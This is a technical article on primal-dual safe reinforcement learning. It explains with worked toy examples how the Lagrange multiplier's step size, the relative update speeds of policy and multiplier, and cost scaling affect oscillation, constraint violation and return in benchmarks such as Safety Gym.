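# How step sizes, update speeds and cost scaling change the results of primal-dual safe reinforcement learning

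## How a learned penalty enforces a cost limit, and which settings it needs

Safe reinforcement learning trains a program to do a task well while keeping some measured harm below a limit. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program, called the agent, interacts with an environment. At each step it observes its situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy, π, is the rule that turns observations into actions, usually a neural network with adjustable parameters θ. An episode is one run from a starting situation to a stopping point, and training adjusts θ to increase J(π), the expected total reward per episode.

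The safe version attaches a second number to each step, the cost. A robot crossing a room might earn reward for getting closer to its goal and incur a cost of 1 for every step it spends inside a danger zone. With J_C(π) for the expected total cost per episode and d for the cost limit, the problem is:

maximize J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

An environment with a reward, a cost and a limit of this kind is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. The limit applies to the average cost per episode, so a policy with a cost of 0 in half its episodes and 50 in the other half satisfies a limit of 25. Theoretical work often gives later steps less weight in the reward and cost totals, while benchmarks usually evaluate the trained policy on unweighted sums.

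A simpler approach would subtract a fixed penalty for cost from the reward and train as usual. Ray, Achiam and Amodei argued against this in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* because a designer can't tell before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. Too small a penalty produces unsafe behavior, and too severe a one may stop the agent from learning anything. A fixed penalty also doesn't address a requirement to stay safe during training. They added that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, which a limit expresses directly. Below that point, reducing cost further no longer makes the system usefully safer.

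### The Lagrangian and its two updates

Primal-dual methods keep the penalty but let training set its size. They work on the Lagrangian, a single expression that combines the objective and the constraint:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ is never negative. The term in brackets is the excess, the amount by which the policy's cost exceeds the limit. Training maximizes L over policies and minimizes it over λ. If the excess is positive, raising λ lowers L without bound, so a policy that breaks the limit cannot remain a good solution as λ grows. If the excess is negative, lowering λ lowers L until λ reaches zero and the penalty disappears.

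In practice each round of training collects some episodes with the current policy and then makes two moves:

θ ← θ + η_θ ∇_θ [J(π) − λ J_C(π)]

λ ← max(0, λ + η_λ (J_C(π) − d))

The first move is the policy update, with step size η_θ. Here ∇_θ is the gradient, the direction in which the bracketed quantity rises fastest as θ changes. The limit d does not appear in the gradient because it does not depend on θ. The second move is the dual update, with step size η_λ. It raises the multiplier in proportion to the excess cost and lowers it when cost is below the limit, while the projection keeps it from going below zero. "Primal" refers to the policy and "dual" to the multiplier.

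In principle, using a learned penalty loses nothing compared with solving the constrained problem directly. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 proof by Paternain and colleagues that constrained reinforcement learning has zero duality gap, meaning that the best value of the penalized problem equals that of the original. The proof requires that some policy stays strictly below the limit (the Slater condition). It concerns exact solutions, so it does not guarantee that a training run with particular step sizes will reach that value.

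### One parameter, worked by hand

Suppose a policy has a single nonnegative parameter x, such as how fast a robot drives. Its reward is 6x − x², its cost is x, and the cost limit is 1.

Without the limit, the best x is 3, where the slope of the reward, 6 − 2x, is zero. The reward there is 9 and the cost is 3, which is three times the limit. With the limit, x can be at most 1, and the reward is still increasing at that point, so the best choice is x = 1, with a reward of 5.

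The Lagrangian is 6x − x² − λ(x − 1). For a given λ, its slope in x is 6 − 2x − λ, which is zero at x = 3 − λ/2. (When λ is 6 or more, the best x is 0, meaning the robot stands still.) The multiplier must be 4 to give x = 1, so λ* = 4. A fixed penalty of 3 would give x = 1.5, which exceeds the limit by 50%. A fixed penalty of 5 would give x = 0.5, which is safe but yields a reward of 2.75 instead of the 5 available at x = 1.

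The value 4 is how much reward the robot gains per extra unit of allowed cost when the limit is raised slightly above 1. For any limit d up to 3, the best reward is 6d − d², which changes at the rate 6 − 2d, or 4 at d = 1. For example, raising the limit from 1 to 1.1 lifts the best reward from 5 to 5.39, a gain of 0.39. If the penalty is exactly 4 per unit of cost, the robot gains nothing from driving slightly faster or slower, and if the penalty is smaller, the robot exceeds the limit.

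Dual updates adjust the multiplier λ to find the right penalty, starting at λ = 0 with a step size of 1. We assume for now that the policy settles completely at x = 3 − λ/2 before each update.

| Update | λ before | x (also the cost) | Reward | Excess | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 6.75 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 1.25 | 5.94 | 0.25 | 3.75 |

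The distance to 4 halves every time. Every policy along the way exceeds the cost limit because the multiplier approaches λ* from below.

A neural network does not fully converge between dual updates, so it lags behind the multiplier, and this lag starts the oscillation in primal-dual training. Suppose x takes a single gradient step of size 0.25 each round instead of being solved for fully, starting again from x = 3 and λ = 0 and updating the multiplier first. In the first round, λ rises to 2, but x only falls to 2.5. The second round gives λ = 3.5 and x = 1.875, and the third gives λ = 4.375 and x ≈ 1.34. The multiplier is now above 4, but it keeps rising because the cost is still above the limit, and x will drop below 1 before it recovers.

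### Why nobody can look up λ* in advance

In the example, the optimal multiplier λ* came from a formula for the reward, but a robot task has no such formula. λ* depends on the best reward achievable at each level of cost. Finding those rewards means training good policies at many levels of cost, which is most of the work the multiplier was supposed to guide. Spoor and colleagues quote Paternain and colleagues as saying that finding λ* "can be as hard as solving the RL problem itself".

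Spoor and colleagues show that λ* corresponds to the slope, at the chosen limit, of the curve that plots the best achievable return (total reward) against cost. The steeper the curve, the more return a slightly tighter limit takes away. The slope can vary greatly along one curve, so a multiplier that suits one limit may not suit another on the same task. In the toy problem, for example, λ* is 2 at a limit of 2 and zero at a limit of 3. When Spoor and colleagues trained policies on eight tasks with the multiplier held fixed, the multiplier value at which cost crossed a given limit varied from task to task.

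### The test beds

Most of the evidence on these methods comes from two families of simulated robot tasks. OpenAI released the first, Safety Gym (described by Ray and colleagues), in November 2019. It has three robots: Point, which moves on a plane with separate controls for turning and driving; Car, which has two independently driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. Each robot can be given three navigation tasks: reaching a series of goal positions (Goal), pressing a series of buttons (Button) or pushing a box to a series of targets (Push). The obstacles are hazards (circles on the floor that the robot should not enter), fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes at random with every episode. The three robots, three tasks and two obstacle densities give 18 environments with constraints.

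The cost is 1 for a step with any unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. The experiments use episodes of 1,000 steps and a cost limit of d = 25, so a policy that meets the limit has unsafe interactions in at most 2.5 percent of its steps on average. Later work has largely kept this limit.

In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the older suite after the software linking it to its physics simulator lost support, and they added robots and tasks. In the new Circle task, the robot earns reward for moving along a circle but must not cross certain walls. The suite also has velocity tasks, in which simulated bodies such as an ant, a hopper or a half-cheetah earn reward for moving fast and incur cost when they break a velocity constraint. The Goal task keeps the cut-off at 1,000 steps.

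The customary limit of 25 requires very different reductions in cost across these tasks. In the results of Ji and colleagues, a policy trained without constraints has a cost of about 48 per episode on the first level of Goal with the Point robot, so meeting the limit requires roughly halving the cost. On the ant velocity task, the unconstrained cost is about 944, so meeting the same limit requires a 97 percent reduction.

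The standard baseline on both suites is PPO-Lagrangian. PPO, or proximal policy optimization, is a widely used policy-gradient method that restricts how far one update can move the policy. PPO-Lagrangian applies it to reward minus λ times cost and adds the dual update. Ray and colleagues compared PPO-Lagrangian with several alternatives across their 18 environments, with three seeds (random starting points) in each. On average, its final return was 24 percent of unconstrained PPO's, and its excess cost over the limit was 2.6 percent of PPO's. Constrained policy optimization, which computes a fresh penalty at every update, kept 78 percent of PPO's return but also 59 percent of its excess cost. The learned penalty therefore roughly enforced the limit but lost most of the reward, and with the Doggo robot its return was essentially zero. Ray and colleagues tuned the settings by hand and cautioned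 that better ones might exist.

Researchers now mostly run these methods from shared code. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) presents a library from Peking University that lists nine primal-dual algorithms, including PPO-Lagrangian. Much the same team released SafePO, a smaller library, together with Safety-Gymnasium. OmniSafe's version of PPO-Lagrangian updates the multiplier from the mean cost of recent episodes, then updates the policy. The policy update uses advantages, which estimate how much better or costlier an action is than the policy's average choice, instead of using J and J_C directly. It combines them as (reward advantage − λ × cost advantage) / (1 + λ). Dividing by 1 + λ keeps a large multiplier from inflating the combined advantage. At λ = 4, reward has a weight of one fifth and cost a weight of four fifths.

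### The settings a user must choose

The CMDP fixes only two of the following settings, the limit and the units, and only once someone has written them down. The published defaults give an idea of the range.

- The dual step size. Ji and colleagues use 0.035 for PPO-Lagrangian with one agent and 0.78 for a version with several agents. The numbers are not comparable, because the first goes with the optimizer Adam and the second with plain gradient descent. Adam divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size. Take the case in SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, a guide to its code, where the multiplier starts at 0.001 and an episode costs 50 against a limit of 25. The dual update as written above would move the multiplier to 0.876. Adam's first step moves it to about 0.036, and would do so for nearly any excess.
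- The initial multiplier, λ0. SafePO's default is 0.001. Spoor and colleagues start at 1.0, a thousand times higher, with the same dual step size of 0.035.
- The form in which the program stores λ. OmniSafe keeps it as one ordinary number, raises any starting value below 0.00001 to that floor, clips the result at zero after each update and offers an optional upper bound. A program can also store the logarithm of λ. The same step then multiplies λ by a factor, where before it added an amount.
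- The policy step size. Ji and colleagues use 0.0003 for PPO-Lagrangian, but this number alone does not determine how fast the policy moves. They also make up to 40 passes over each batch of data and set a target for how much the policy's action probabilities may shift in one update.
- The units of reward and cost. Doubling every reward doubles λ*, although the task is the same. In Ji and colleagues' results the unconstrained return is about 26 on the Point robot's Goal task and about 5,900 on the ant velocity task. Libraries offer to normalize rewards and costs, which is one more choice. SafePO's developers found that normalizing rewards did not always help, particularly on the hopper and walker velocity tasks.
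- The cost limit, d. It determines λ*, and it also enters every dual update through the excess.

The effect of these settings depends on the length of training. SafePO updates the multiplier once per epoch, so a run of 10 million steps with 20,000 steps per epoch has 500 updates. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.035, the multiplier moves by roughly 0.035 per update as long as the cost stays on the same side of the limit. Climbing from near zero to 4 therefore takes about 115 updates, almost a quarter of the run. The cost is probably above the limit for most of that time.

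*Lagrangian Methods*, the OmniSafe library's guide to these algorithms, calls them "sensitive to hyperparameter selection" (a hyperparameter is a setting chosen by the user, not learned in training). According to the guide, if λ0 or the dual step size is large, the agent may end up with low reward; otherwise it may violate the constraint. The guide also lists overshoot and the need for different settings on different tasks among the method's problems.

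In the appendix to the Safety-Gymnasium paper, Ji and colleagues give a similar warning. They agree that a high λ0 makes early exploration safer and may interfere with the task, but they associate a high dual step size with excessive oscillation and slow convergence, and a low one with slow convergence as well. The worked example fits their account better, since a multiplier that moves too fast for the policy overshoots and produces too much cost at one moment and too little reward at another. Neither warning comes with measurements of how large the effect is.

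## The multiplier's step size: a sweep on Safety Gym

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) measured the effect of the dual step size three years before Ji and colleagues published their warning. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, they trained agents on four Safety Gym tasks at widely different step sizes and recorded the final return and the violations during training. They write the step size as K_I, where the "I" stands for integral, a term from control engineering.

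An integral controller sets its output in proportion to the running total of past errors. The dual update does the same with excess cost. If the multiplier λ starts at zero and is never clipped there, it equals K_I times the sum of all the excesses so far. It therefore keeps rising until cost falls back to the limit, which explains the overshoot in the previous section's example. In one of their runs, Stooke and colleagues found cost and multiplier a quarter of a cycle out of phase, which they call characteristic of a badly tuned integral controller.

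### What the sweep varied and recorded

The four tasks were PointGoal1 with a cost limit of 25, CarButton1 and DoggoGoal2 with limits of 50, and DoggoButton1 with a limit of 200. The final digit in each name is the difficulty level, which sets the number and type of hazards. The agent was a version of PPO-Lagrangian with a larger network than usual and some memory of earlier observations. In each iteration it collected 128 steps from each of 104 parallel copies of the environment, or about 13,300 steps. It then updated the multiplier once and made eight passes over the data to update the policy. A run of 40 million steps contained about 3,000 multiplier updates. The multiplier started at zero, and the policy gradient was divided by 1 + λ, as in the later libraries.

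The values of K_I that Stooke and colleagues discuss run from 0.0001 to 0.1, a thousandfold range. For each setting they averaged four runs. Besides the final return they computed the summed violation over training:

C = Σ_k max(0, J_C(π_k) − d)

Here π_k is the policy at iteration k, and J_C is the undiscounted cost per episode. Costs below the limit do not cancel costs above it. With a limit of 50, three iterations with costs of 80, 40 and 60 contribute 30, 0 and 10. A run can therefore end within its limit and still have a large C, which matters if the agent learns on a real robot.

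With the ordinary dual update, cost on DoggoGoal2 oscillated around the limit in long, high waves when the step size K_I was low. As K_I rose, the waves became shorter and lower and eventually disappeared. This made training safer, but the final return fell at the large values of K_I.

This seems to contradict Ji and colleagues, who associate a high multiplier learning rate with excessive oscillation. The toy problem from the previous section largely reconciles the two findings.

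### The policy and the multiplier as a damped oscillator

The robot's driving speed is x, its reward is 6x − x², its cost is x and the limit is 1. Suppose now that the policy and the multiplier both move continuously, the policy at speed a and the multiplier at speed b. With a prime for the rate of change over training time:

x′ = a(6 − 2x − λ)

λ′ = b(x − 1)

Both rates are zero at x = 1 and λ = 4, the solution found earlier. Let y = x − 1 be the excess cost. Differentiating the first equation gives y″ = −2a y′ − aλ′, and substituting the second gives:

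y″ + 2a y′ + ab y = 0

The same equation describes a weight on a spring with friction, where ab is the stiffness and 2a is the friction. Substituting e^(st) gives the characteristic equation s² + 2as + ab = 0, whose roots are s = −a ± √(a² − ab). If b is at most a, both roots are real and the excess dies away without oscillating. If b exceeds a, the square root is imaginary and the excess oscillates with a period of 2π/√(a(b − a)) while its amplitude decays at rate a. The run in the previous section that overshot had a policy step size of 0.25 and a dual step size of 1, so b was four times a.

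The friction comes entirely from the policy's update. A faster multiplier increases the restoring force but adds no friction, so once b is above a, raising it further does not make the oscillations die out sooner. The factor 2 in the friction term is the curvature of the reward, or how quickly its slope falls as x grows. For a general curvature h, the system oscillates when b > ah²/4, so there is no reason to expect one threshold for all tasks. A task whose reward keeps climbing steadily with risk has little curvature, so it oscillates at multiplier speeds that would not cause oscillation in a task with higher curvature.

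The analysis goes back to *Constrained Differential Optimization*, in which Platt and Barr treated systems with many parameters. There, a matrix of curvatures replaces the friction term. If the matrix is positive definite, it damps motion in every direction, and the system settles on a solution that meets the constraint. This condition is not guaranteed for neural-network policies. In an experiment in *Analog Circuits for Constrained Optimization*, a circuit had to keep two voltages equal, and an oscilloscope showed that stronger constraint forces made the voltages oscillate around the target before they settled.

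### Smaller waves in cost, larger swings in the multiplier

Stooke and colleagues started every run from a randomly initialized agent, which is closer to a robot standing still than to one driving at full speed. The toy robot therefore starts at x = 0 with λ = 0. The multiplier stays at 0 until the cost reaches the limit. At that moment x is 1, as it should be, but λ is 4 too low. The table shows what happens next when the policy speed a is 1. The summed violation, the continuous counterpart of C, is the area below the cost curve and above the limit.

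| Multiplier speed b | Highest cost | Highest λ | Time between cost peaks | Summed violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.75 | 4, approached from below | no oscillation | 16 |
| 1 | 2.47 | 4, approached from below | no oscillation | 4 |
| 4 | 2.09 | 4.65 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| 25 | 1.60 | 6.11 | 1.3 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 1.35 | 6.92 | 0.63 | 0.15 |

In the oscillating rows, a higher step size makes the waves in cost shorter and lower, as it did in the sweep, but makes the multiplier overshoot its target by more. So a high step size can increase oscillation in λ while reducing it in cost. Ji and colleagues do not specify which of the two they mean.

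The fall in violation follows from the dual update. The multiplier has to climb from 0 to 4, and only excess cost raises it, by b per unit of excess. The net excess over training must therefore be 4/b, so when b is small, the agent behaves unsafely a great deal before the penalty is large enough.

However, if the robot starts at its unconstrained speed of 3, with λ at 0, a faster multiplier makes the cost drop further below the limit on its first swing. The cost falls to 0.67 when b is 4, and the robot stops when b is 25. So for an agent that has already learned an unsafe policy, the toy problem supports the warning about oscillation, even if the warning refers to cost.

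In the equation, the waves shrink as b grows but never vanish, whereas Stooke and colleagues saw them disappear in the sweep. This is probably because noise in real cost measurements hides small, rapid waves.

### Why the return fell

The oscillator equation cannot explain the lost reward, because the robot in it ends at x = 1 with a reward of 5 for every value of b.

Stooke and colleagues looked for the cause on DoggoButton1 by comparing the ordinary update at K_I = 0.001 and K_I = 0.1. They plotted the multiplier as u = λ/(1 + λ), the weight of cost in the policy update. This weight is 0 when the multiplier is 0 and approaches 1 as the multiplier grows.

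At K_I = 0.1 the cost no longer oscillated, but u jumped between its extremes over the first 500 iterations. The policy update therefore alternated between depending almost entirely on cost (u near 1) and almost entirely on reward (u near 0). Stooke and colleagues attribute the lower return to these jumps. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately, for instance by making u fluctuate artificially at a low K_I.

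Two features of real training that the differential equation leaves out can produce such jumps.

One of them is noise in the cost estimate. Episodes last 1,000 steps, so only about 13 finish in an iteration of 13,300 steps, and the average cost used in the update is a rough estimate. An error of 20 in that estimate moves λ by 2 at K_I = 0.1, enough to take u from 0 to 0.67. At K_I = 0.001 the same error moves λ by only 0.02 and barely changes u, so the noise averages out over many iterations instead of strongly affecting each policy update.

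The other is that the updates come in separate steps. Return to the version of the toy problem in which the multiplier updates first and x then takes one gradient step of size 0.25. Working out the same stability condition for separate steps shows that the swings die out only if the dual step size is below 12. At 20, the run falls into a cycle:

- With x = 1.5 and λ = 0, the excess of 0.5 raises λ to 10, and the next policy step takes x down to 0.
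- With x = 0 and λ = 10, cost is 1 below the limit. The update sends λ back to its floor, and x returns to 1.5.

The weight u alternates between 0 and 0.91. The robot stands still in half of its rounds and drives too fast in the other half. Its average cost is 0.75, below the limit of 1, but its average reward is about 3.4 instead of 5. PPO's cap on the size of a policy update would keep a real agent from switching this abruptly. Still, the cycle shows how a run can look safe on average while large swings in the multiplier reduce the reward by a third.

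### Adding a proportional term

The remedy that Stooke and colleagues proposed is to let λ respond to the current excess as well as to the accumulated one. In each iteration their rule computes:

Δ = J_C − d

I ← max(0, I + Δ)

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D D)

Here D is the recent rise in cost, or zero if cost has fallen. If K_P and K_D are both zero, this is the ordinary dual update. If only K_D is zero, it is a PI update, and if all three gains are nonzero, it is a PID update. The sweep varied K_I for the ordinary update and for PI updates with K_P at 0.25 and at 1.

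A proportional term supplies the friction that a faster multiplier lacks. If its strength in the toy problem is c, the multiplier's equation becomes λ′ = b y + c y′, and the excess obeys:

y″ + a(2 + c) y′ + ab y = 0

Oscillation now starts only when b exceeds a(1 + c/2)². At c = 2, for example, the multiplier can be four times as fast as the policy without overshoot. The integral term is still needed because the proportional term is zero when the robot is at the speed limit, so it cannot hold λ at 4 by itself. With c = 4 and no integral term, the robot would settle at a speed of 1.67, two thirds over the limit.

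On DoggoGoal2, both values of K_P reduced most of the oscillations to the level of the noise for K_I above 0.0001, and the return stayed relatively high for K_I below 0.1, so most of the thousandfold span was usable. When Stooke and colleagues plotted final return against summed violation, PI updates reached combinations of high return and low violation that the ordinary update did not reach at any K_I they tried. On this task, the proportional term therefore improved the best available trade-off between return and violation, as well as making the step size easier to tune.

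The summed violation improved on all four tasks as long as K_I was below about 0.1. Above that value, the integral term dominated and the improvement disappeared. The toy problem has a similar limit, because for any fixed c, a large enough b brings the oscillation back.

The comparison on DoggoButton1 included a PI run at K_I = 0.001, the same moderate value as one of the ordinary runs. It damped most of the cost oscillation, while u held fairly steady and the return stayed high. Part of this steadiness probably comes from the proportional term's use of a running average of the excess, which gives 95 percent of its weight to the past, so a single noisy batch has little effect on it. In separate runs on the same task, at K_I = 0.01, a K_P of 1 damped the oscillations at cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200.

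The evidence for robustness to K_I is fairly strong by the standards of this literature, though each setting had only four runs. The evidence is much weaker for K_P, a new setting the user has to choose, because the sweep tried only two nonzero values. Ji and colleagues warn that a K_P that is too large makes the multiplier oscillate and performance deteriorate, while one that is too small makes the multiplier respond slowly. Their defaults are 0.1 for K_P and 0.01 for K_I.

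The figure of 0.1 also doesn't carry over to other code as an upper bound. Stooke and colleagues list a cost scaling of one tenth among their settings, and they say that multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on training as dividing K_I by ten. The default of 0.035 that Ji and colleagues use for PPO-Lagrangian is a learning rate for Adam, so it isn't comparable, even though it looks close to the top of the range.

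### A second measurement, on simulated cars

Two years later, an independent group, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), studied the step size with off-policy methods in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*. These methods store past experience and learn from it repeatedly, whereas PPO discards each batch after use. The group's multiplier update also uses a learned estimate of future discounted cost instead of the measured cost of recent episodes.

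The study covers two tasks, which an earlier workshop paper, *SafeRL-Kit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), describes in more detail. In Car-SpeedLimit, a four-wheeled race car earns reward for driving along an avenue and incurs a cost of 1 for every step above 1.5 meters per second. Without a constraint, the trained car breaks the speed limit at almost every step. In MetaDrive, a driving simulator, the car must reach a series of markers and incurs costs for collisions and for leaving the road. Training took 500,000 steps on Car-SpeedLimit and a million on MetaDrive. Both papers report the same step-size study, so they count as one measurement.

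On Car-SpeedLimit, Zhang and colleagues varied the learning rate of a single multiplier. On MetaDrive they did the same for Feasible Actor-Critic, which uses a second neural network to output a separate multiplier for each situation the car is in. They found that oscillation in λ caused noticeable deviations in the learning curves and that raising the learning rate could degrade performance "dramatically". The effect was stronger for Feasible Actor-Critic, perhaps because one change to the second network's weights shifts the multipliers for many situations at once.

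These results agree with the Safety Gym sweep that updating the multiplier too fast reduces performance, and they show that the problem also occurs outside PPO. Zhang and colleagues identify λ as the quantity that oscillates, which fits the reading of the sweep given above. But they describe the damage only in words and learning curves, without a summary measure like C, so its size can't be compared with the loss in the sweep.

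They advise keeping the multiplier's learning rate far below the policy's. Their defaults are 0.00001 for the multiplier and 0.0003 for the policy, a factor of 30. The multiplier network in Feasible Actor-Critic also updates only once for every six policy updates. Even at a learning rate of 0.00001, the multiplier λ can reach 1 in about a thousand updates. A car that speeds all the time has a discounted cost of about 100 at their discount factor of 0.99, so their update rule raises λ by about 0.001 per update.

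Even at the default step size, the single-multiplier method was erratic on the car task. Its mean return over five seeds was 566, with a 95 percent confidence interval of ±69. In the same comparison, a method from the workshop paper that replaces the learned multiplier with a fixed penalty reached 685 ± 3 and incurred slightly less cost. The step size alone can't explain the difference, because the two methods also apply the constraint differently. Zhang and colleagues, like Stooke and colleagues, were also proposing a replacement for the ordinary update, so they had less reason to search for its best settings.

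## How fast the multiplier should move relative to the policy

Zhang and colleagues advise updating the multiplier much more slowly than the policy, and a long line of theoretical work supports this advice. Other theoretical work supports the reverse, also with a convergence proof.

### The case for a slow multiplier

The older recommendation comes from stochastic approximation, the study of iterative methods that work from noisy estimates. It concerns algorithms with a critic, a network that estimates the future reward or cost of an action so that the policy update need not rely on complete episodes. The critic gets the largest step size, the policy a smaller one and the multiplier the smallest. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give a modern version of the conditions. Number the learners from fastest to slowest, and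 let ζ_i(k) be the step size of learner i at update k. Then:

Σ ζ_i(k) = ∞, Σ ζ_i(k)² < ∞, ζ_{i+1}(k) / ζ_i(k) → 0

The first condition lets the critic, policy and multiplier each move as far as necessary. The second makes the steps shrink fast enough for noise to average out, and the third keeps the three update speeds separate. For example, steps of k^(−0.6) for the critic, k^(−0.8) for the policy and 1/k for the multiplier meet all three conditions. The policy's step is then about 4 times the multiplier's after 1,000 updates and about 16 times after a million.

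The separation allows a proof in stages. The multiplier hardly changes while the policy moves, so training the policy is an ordinary learning problem with a fixed penalty, and the policy approaches a local optimum. The policy adjusts before the multiplier moves noticeably, so every dual update uses the cost of a nearly settled policy, as in the first run of the toy problem, where λ approached 4 without overshooting.

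For problems with finitely many states and actions, Ganai and colleagues prove that the policy converges with probability one to a local optimum of their objective. In *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (2023), Ding, Zhang and colleagues describe similar limits in earlier guarantees. They classify Borkar's 2005 result as asymptotic, meaning that it describes the limit of infinitely many updates and gives no rate. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor's result for Reward Constrained Policy Optimization, a 2018 primal-dual method, guarantees only a local solution. A user can't work out from such theorems how slowly the multiplier should move in a run with 500 dual updates.

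### The case for a fast multiplier

The opposite ordering appears in the analysis by Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, of a PPO-based method that adds a correction to the policy update whenever cost exceeds the limit. They apply a 2020 theorem by Lin, Jin and Jordan on min-max problems that are nonconvex in one variable and concave in the other. The Lagrangian has this form because reward and cost depend on the policy parameters θ in complicated ways, while λ enters only linearly. The proof uses these step sizes:

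η_θ of order ε⁴ / (L³ G² λ_max²)

η_λ of order 1 / L

Here ε is the desired accuracy and λ_max is a cap on the multiplier. G bounds the slope of the Lagrangian in θ, and L bounds how quickly its gradient changes. Halving ε makes the policy step 16 times smaller but does not change the dual step. The number of updates grows as 1/ε⁶, so halving ε multiplies it by 64.

To see why this ordering can work, suppose the multiplier moves so fast that it always takes its worst value for the current policy. Because the Lagrangian is linear in λ, that value is λ_max when cost is above the limit and zero when cost is below it. Leaving aside CSPO's extra correction, the policy then maximizes:

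J(π) − λ_max · max(0, J_C(π) − d)

When the multiplier moves much faster than the policy, it acts as a fixed penalty that switches on at the limit. In the toy problem, any cap above λ* = 4 puts the best speed at exactly 1, and a lower cap leaves it too high. With a cap of 10, the slope of the objective jumps from 4 just below the limit to −6 just above it. Large policy steps would therefore bounce back and forth across the limit, which helps explain why the policy step has to be so small and why a higher cap requires an even smaller one.

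The cap has to exceed λ*, which is unknown, but a known safe policy gives an upper bound on it. Ding and colleagues prove that λ* is at most the reward lost by using the known safe policy instead of the best safe policy, divided by the known policy's margin below the limit. For example, a robot that stands still earns 5 less reward than the best safe policy and has a margin of 1, so λ* is at most 5.

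The two proofs differ in whether the policy or the multiplier has to settle quickly. With a slow multiplier, the algorithm has to solve a new reinforcement learning problem for each value of λ, and the policy may converge to a local optimum. With a fast multiplier, only λ has to settle quickly, which is easier because it is a single number with a simple best response. This allows a finite-time rate, but it requires extremely small policy steps.

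The CSPO analysis also uses a weaker definition of a solution than the textbook one. Belouadah and colleagues list four conditions: the Lagrangian's slope in θ is at most ε, the excess cost is at most ε, λ is not negative, and λ times the excess is at most ε, where a cost below the limit counts as zero excess. In the toy problem, the overcautious policy with λ = 5 and a speed of 0.5 meets all four. The textbook form of the last condition would exclude this case, because it requires λ times the distance from the limit to be near zero whether the cost is above or below the limit.

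The proof covers an idealized algorithm with one policy step per dual update. In their experiments, Belouadah and colleagues update λ once per epoch of 20,000 environment steps. If each of their 10 update iterations is a full pass over the data in batches of 512, the policy takes up to about 390 policy steps between updates of λ. They prove separately that the policy approaches a stationary point during those steps while λ stays fixed, which is the reasoning behind a slow multiplier.

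### Constant steps for natural policy gradients

Ding and colleagues avoid shrinking step sizes by using the natural policy gradient, which rescales each policy update according to how strongly the parameters affect the action probabilities. For a policy with a separate parameter for every state and action, a discount factor γ and a planned run of T updates, they set:

η_θ = 2 log|A|

η_λ = 2(1 − γ) / √T

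|A| is the number of actions. The policy step stays the same however long the run is, while a longer run calls for a smaller dual step. With 4 actions, γ = 0.99 and 10,000 updates, the steps are about 2.8 and 0.0002, so the multiplier is again the slow learner.

With exact gradients and a Slater condition, the average shortfall in reward over the run, relative to the global optimum, is at most 7 / ((1 − γ)² √T). The constraint violation has a bound of the same order. Neither bound depends on the number of states, and these guarantees improve considerably on the local results.

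However, these bounds are too loose to guide a real run. In the example, the bound on the shortfall is 700, but the discounted reward cannot exceed 100 because each step earns at most 1. Reducing the bound to 1 would take 4.9 billion updates. The guarantee on violations applies to an average in which policies below the limit offset policies above it, unlike the summed violation that Stooke and colleagues measured. It also does not cover the last policy of the run.

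### Two experiments that changed the speeds

Ganai and colleagues designed the RESPO algorithm to reach zero cost wherever this is achievable. It trains an additional network, the feasibility function p, to estimate the probability that even the safest policy will violate the constraint from a given state. RESPO trains the policy to maximize reward minus λ times cost where p is near 0, and only to reduce cost where p is near 1.

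In the paper's theory, the feasibility function should update more slowly than the policy and faster than the multiplier. The learning rates start at 0.001 for the critics, 0.0003 for the policy, 0.0001 for the feasibility function and 0.00005 for the multiplier. These rates follow the prescribed order but don't meet the third condition on the step sizes, because all four fall linearly to zero together and the policy's rate stays at six times the multiplier's instead of growing relative to it.

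Ganai and colleagues then changed only the feasibility function's rate. Multiplying it by ten made it higher than the policy's rate, and dividing it by ten made it lower than the multiplier's. Either change cut the return by about half, while violations generally stayed the same. Multiplying or dividing it by 100 cut the return to effectively zero, and violations generally fell.

When p learned too slowly, λ exploded. RESPO's dual update raises λ in proportion to the estimated cost times (1 − p). With a cost limit of zero, this quantity is never negative, so λ cannot decrease. It stops growing only when costs disappear or p marks the remaining costs as unavoidable. If p takes too long to do so, λ grows until the cost penalty outweighs the reward. When p learns too fast, it describes the current policy instead of the safest one, so costs in a state can look unavoidable merely because the current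 policy handles that state badly.

The ablation shows that the speed of the feasibility function matters a great deal. It is only indirect evidence about how fast the multiplier should move relative to the policy, because their relative speed never changed. The most extreme learning rates, 0.01 and 0.000001, might also have failed for simpler reasons, since a network trained at 0.000001 barely learns. With an ordinary cost limit of 25, λ could have come down again whenever cost fell below the limit.

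*Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (Simsir, Demiray and Oguz, 2026) reports a second result for one of its baselines, a Lagrangian version of soft actor-critic (SAC), which is an off-policy method in which the "actor" is the policy. On the Goal tasks, this baseline used learning rates of 0.000005 for the actor, 0.001 for the critics and 0.00001 for the multiplier. Raising the actor's rate to 0.0003 reduced the return on PointGoal1 to about zero.

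The run failed when the actor's learning rate was raised from half the multiplier's to 30 times the multiplier's. This would contradict the case for a slow multiplier if only the ratio of those two rates mattered, but the same change also reduced the ratio of the critics' rate to the actor's from 200 to about 3. The policy may therefore have changed too fast for the critics to keep up, and the slow-multiplier theory also requires them to keep up. This explanation is a guess, because Simsir and colleagues mention the collapse in only one sentence, without giving a cause or the number of seeds.

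The low rate isn't a general rule for SAC either. On the Circle tasks, Simsir and colleagues ran the same baseline with an actor learning rate of 0.0003, a deeper network and other changes.

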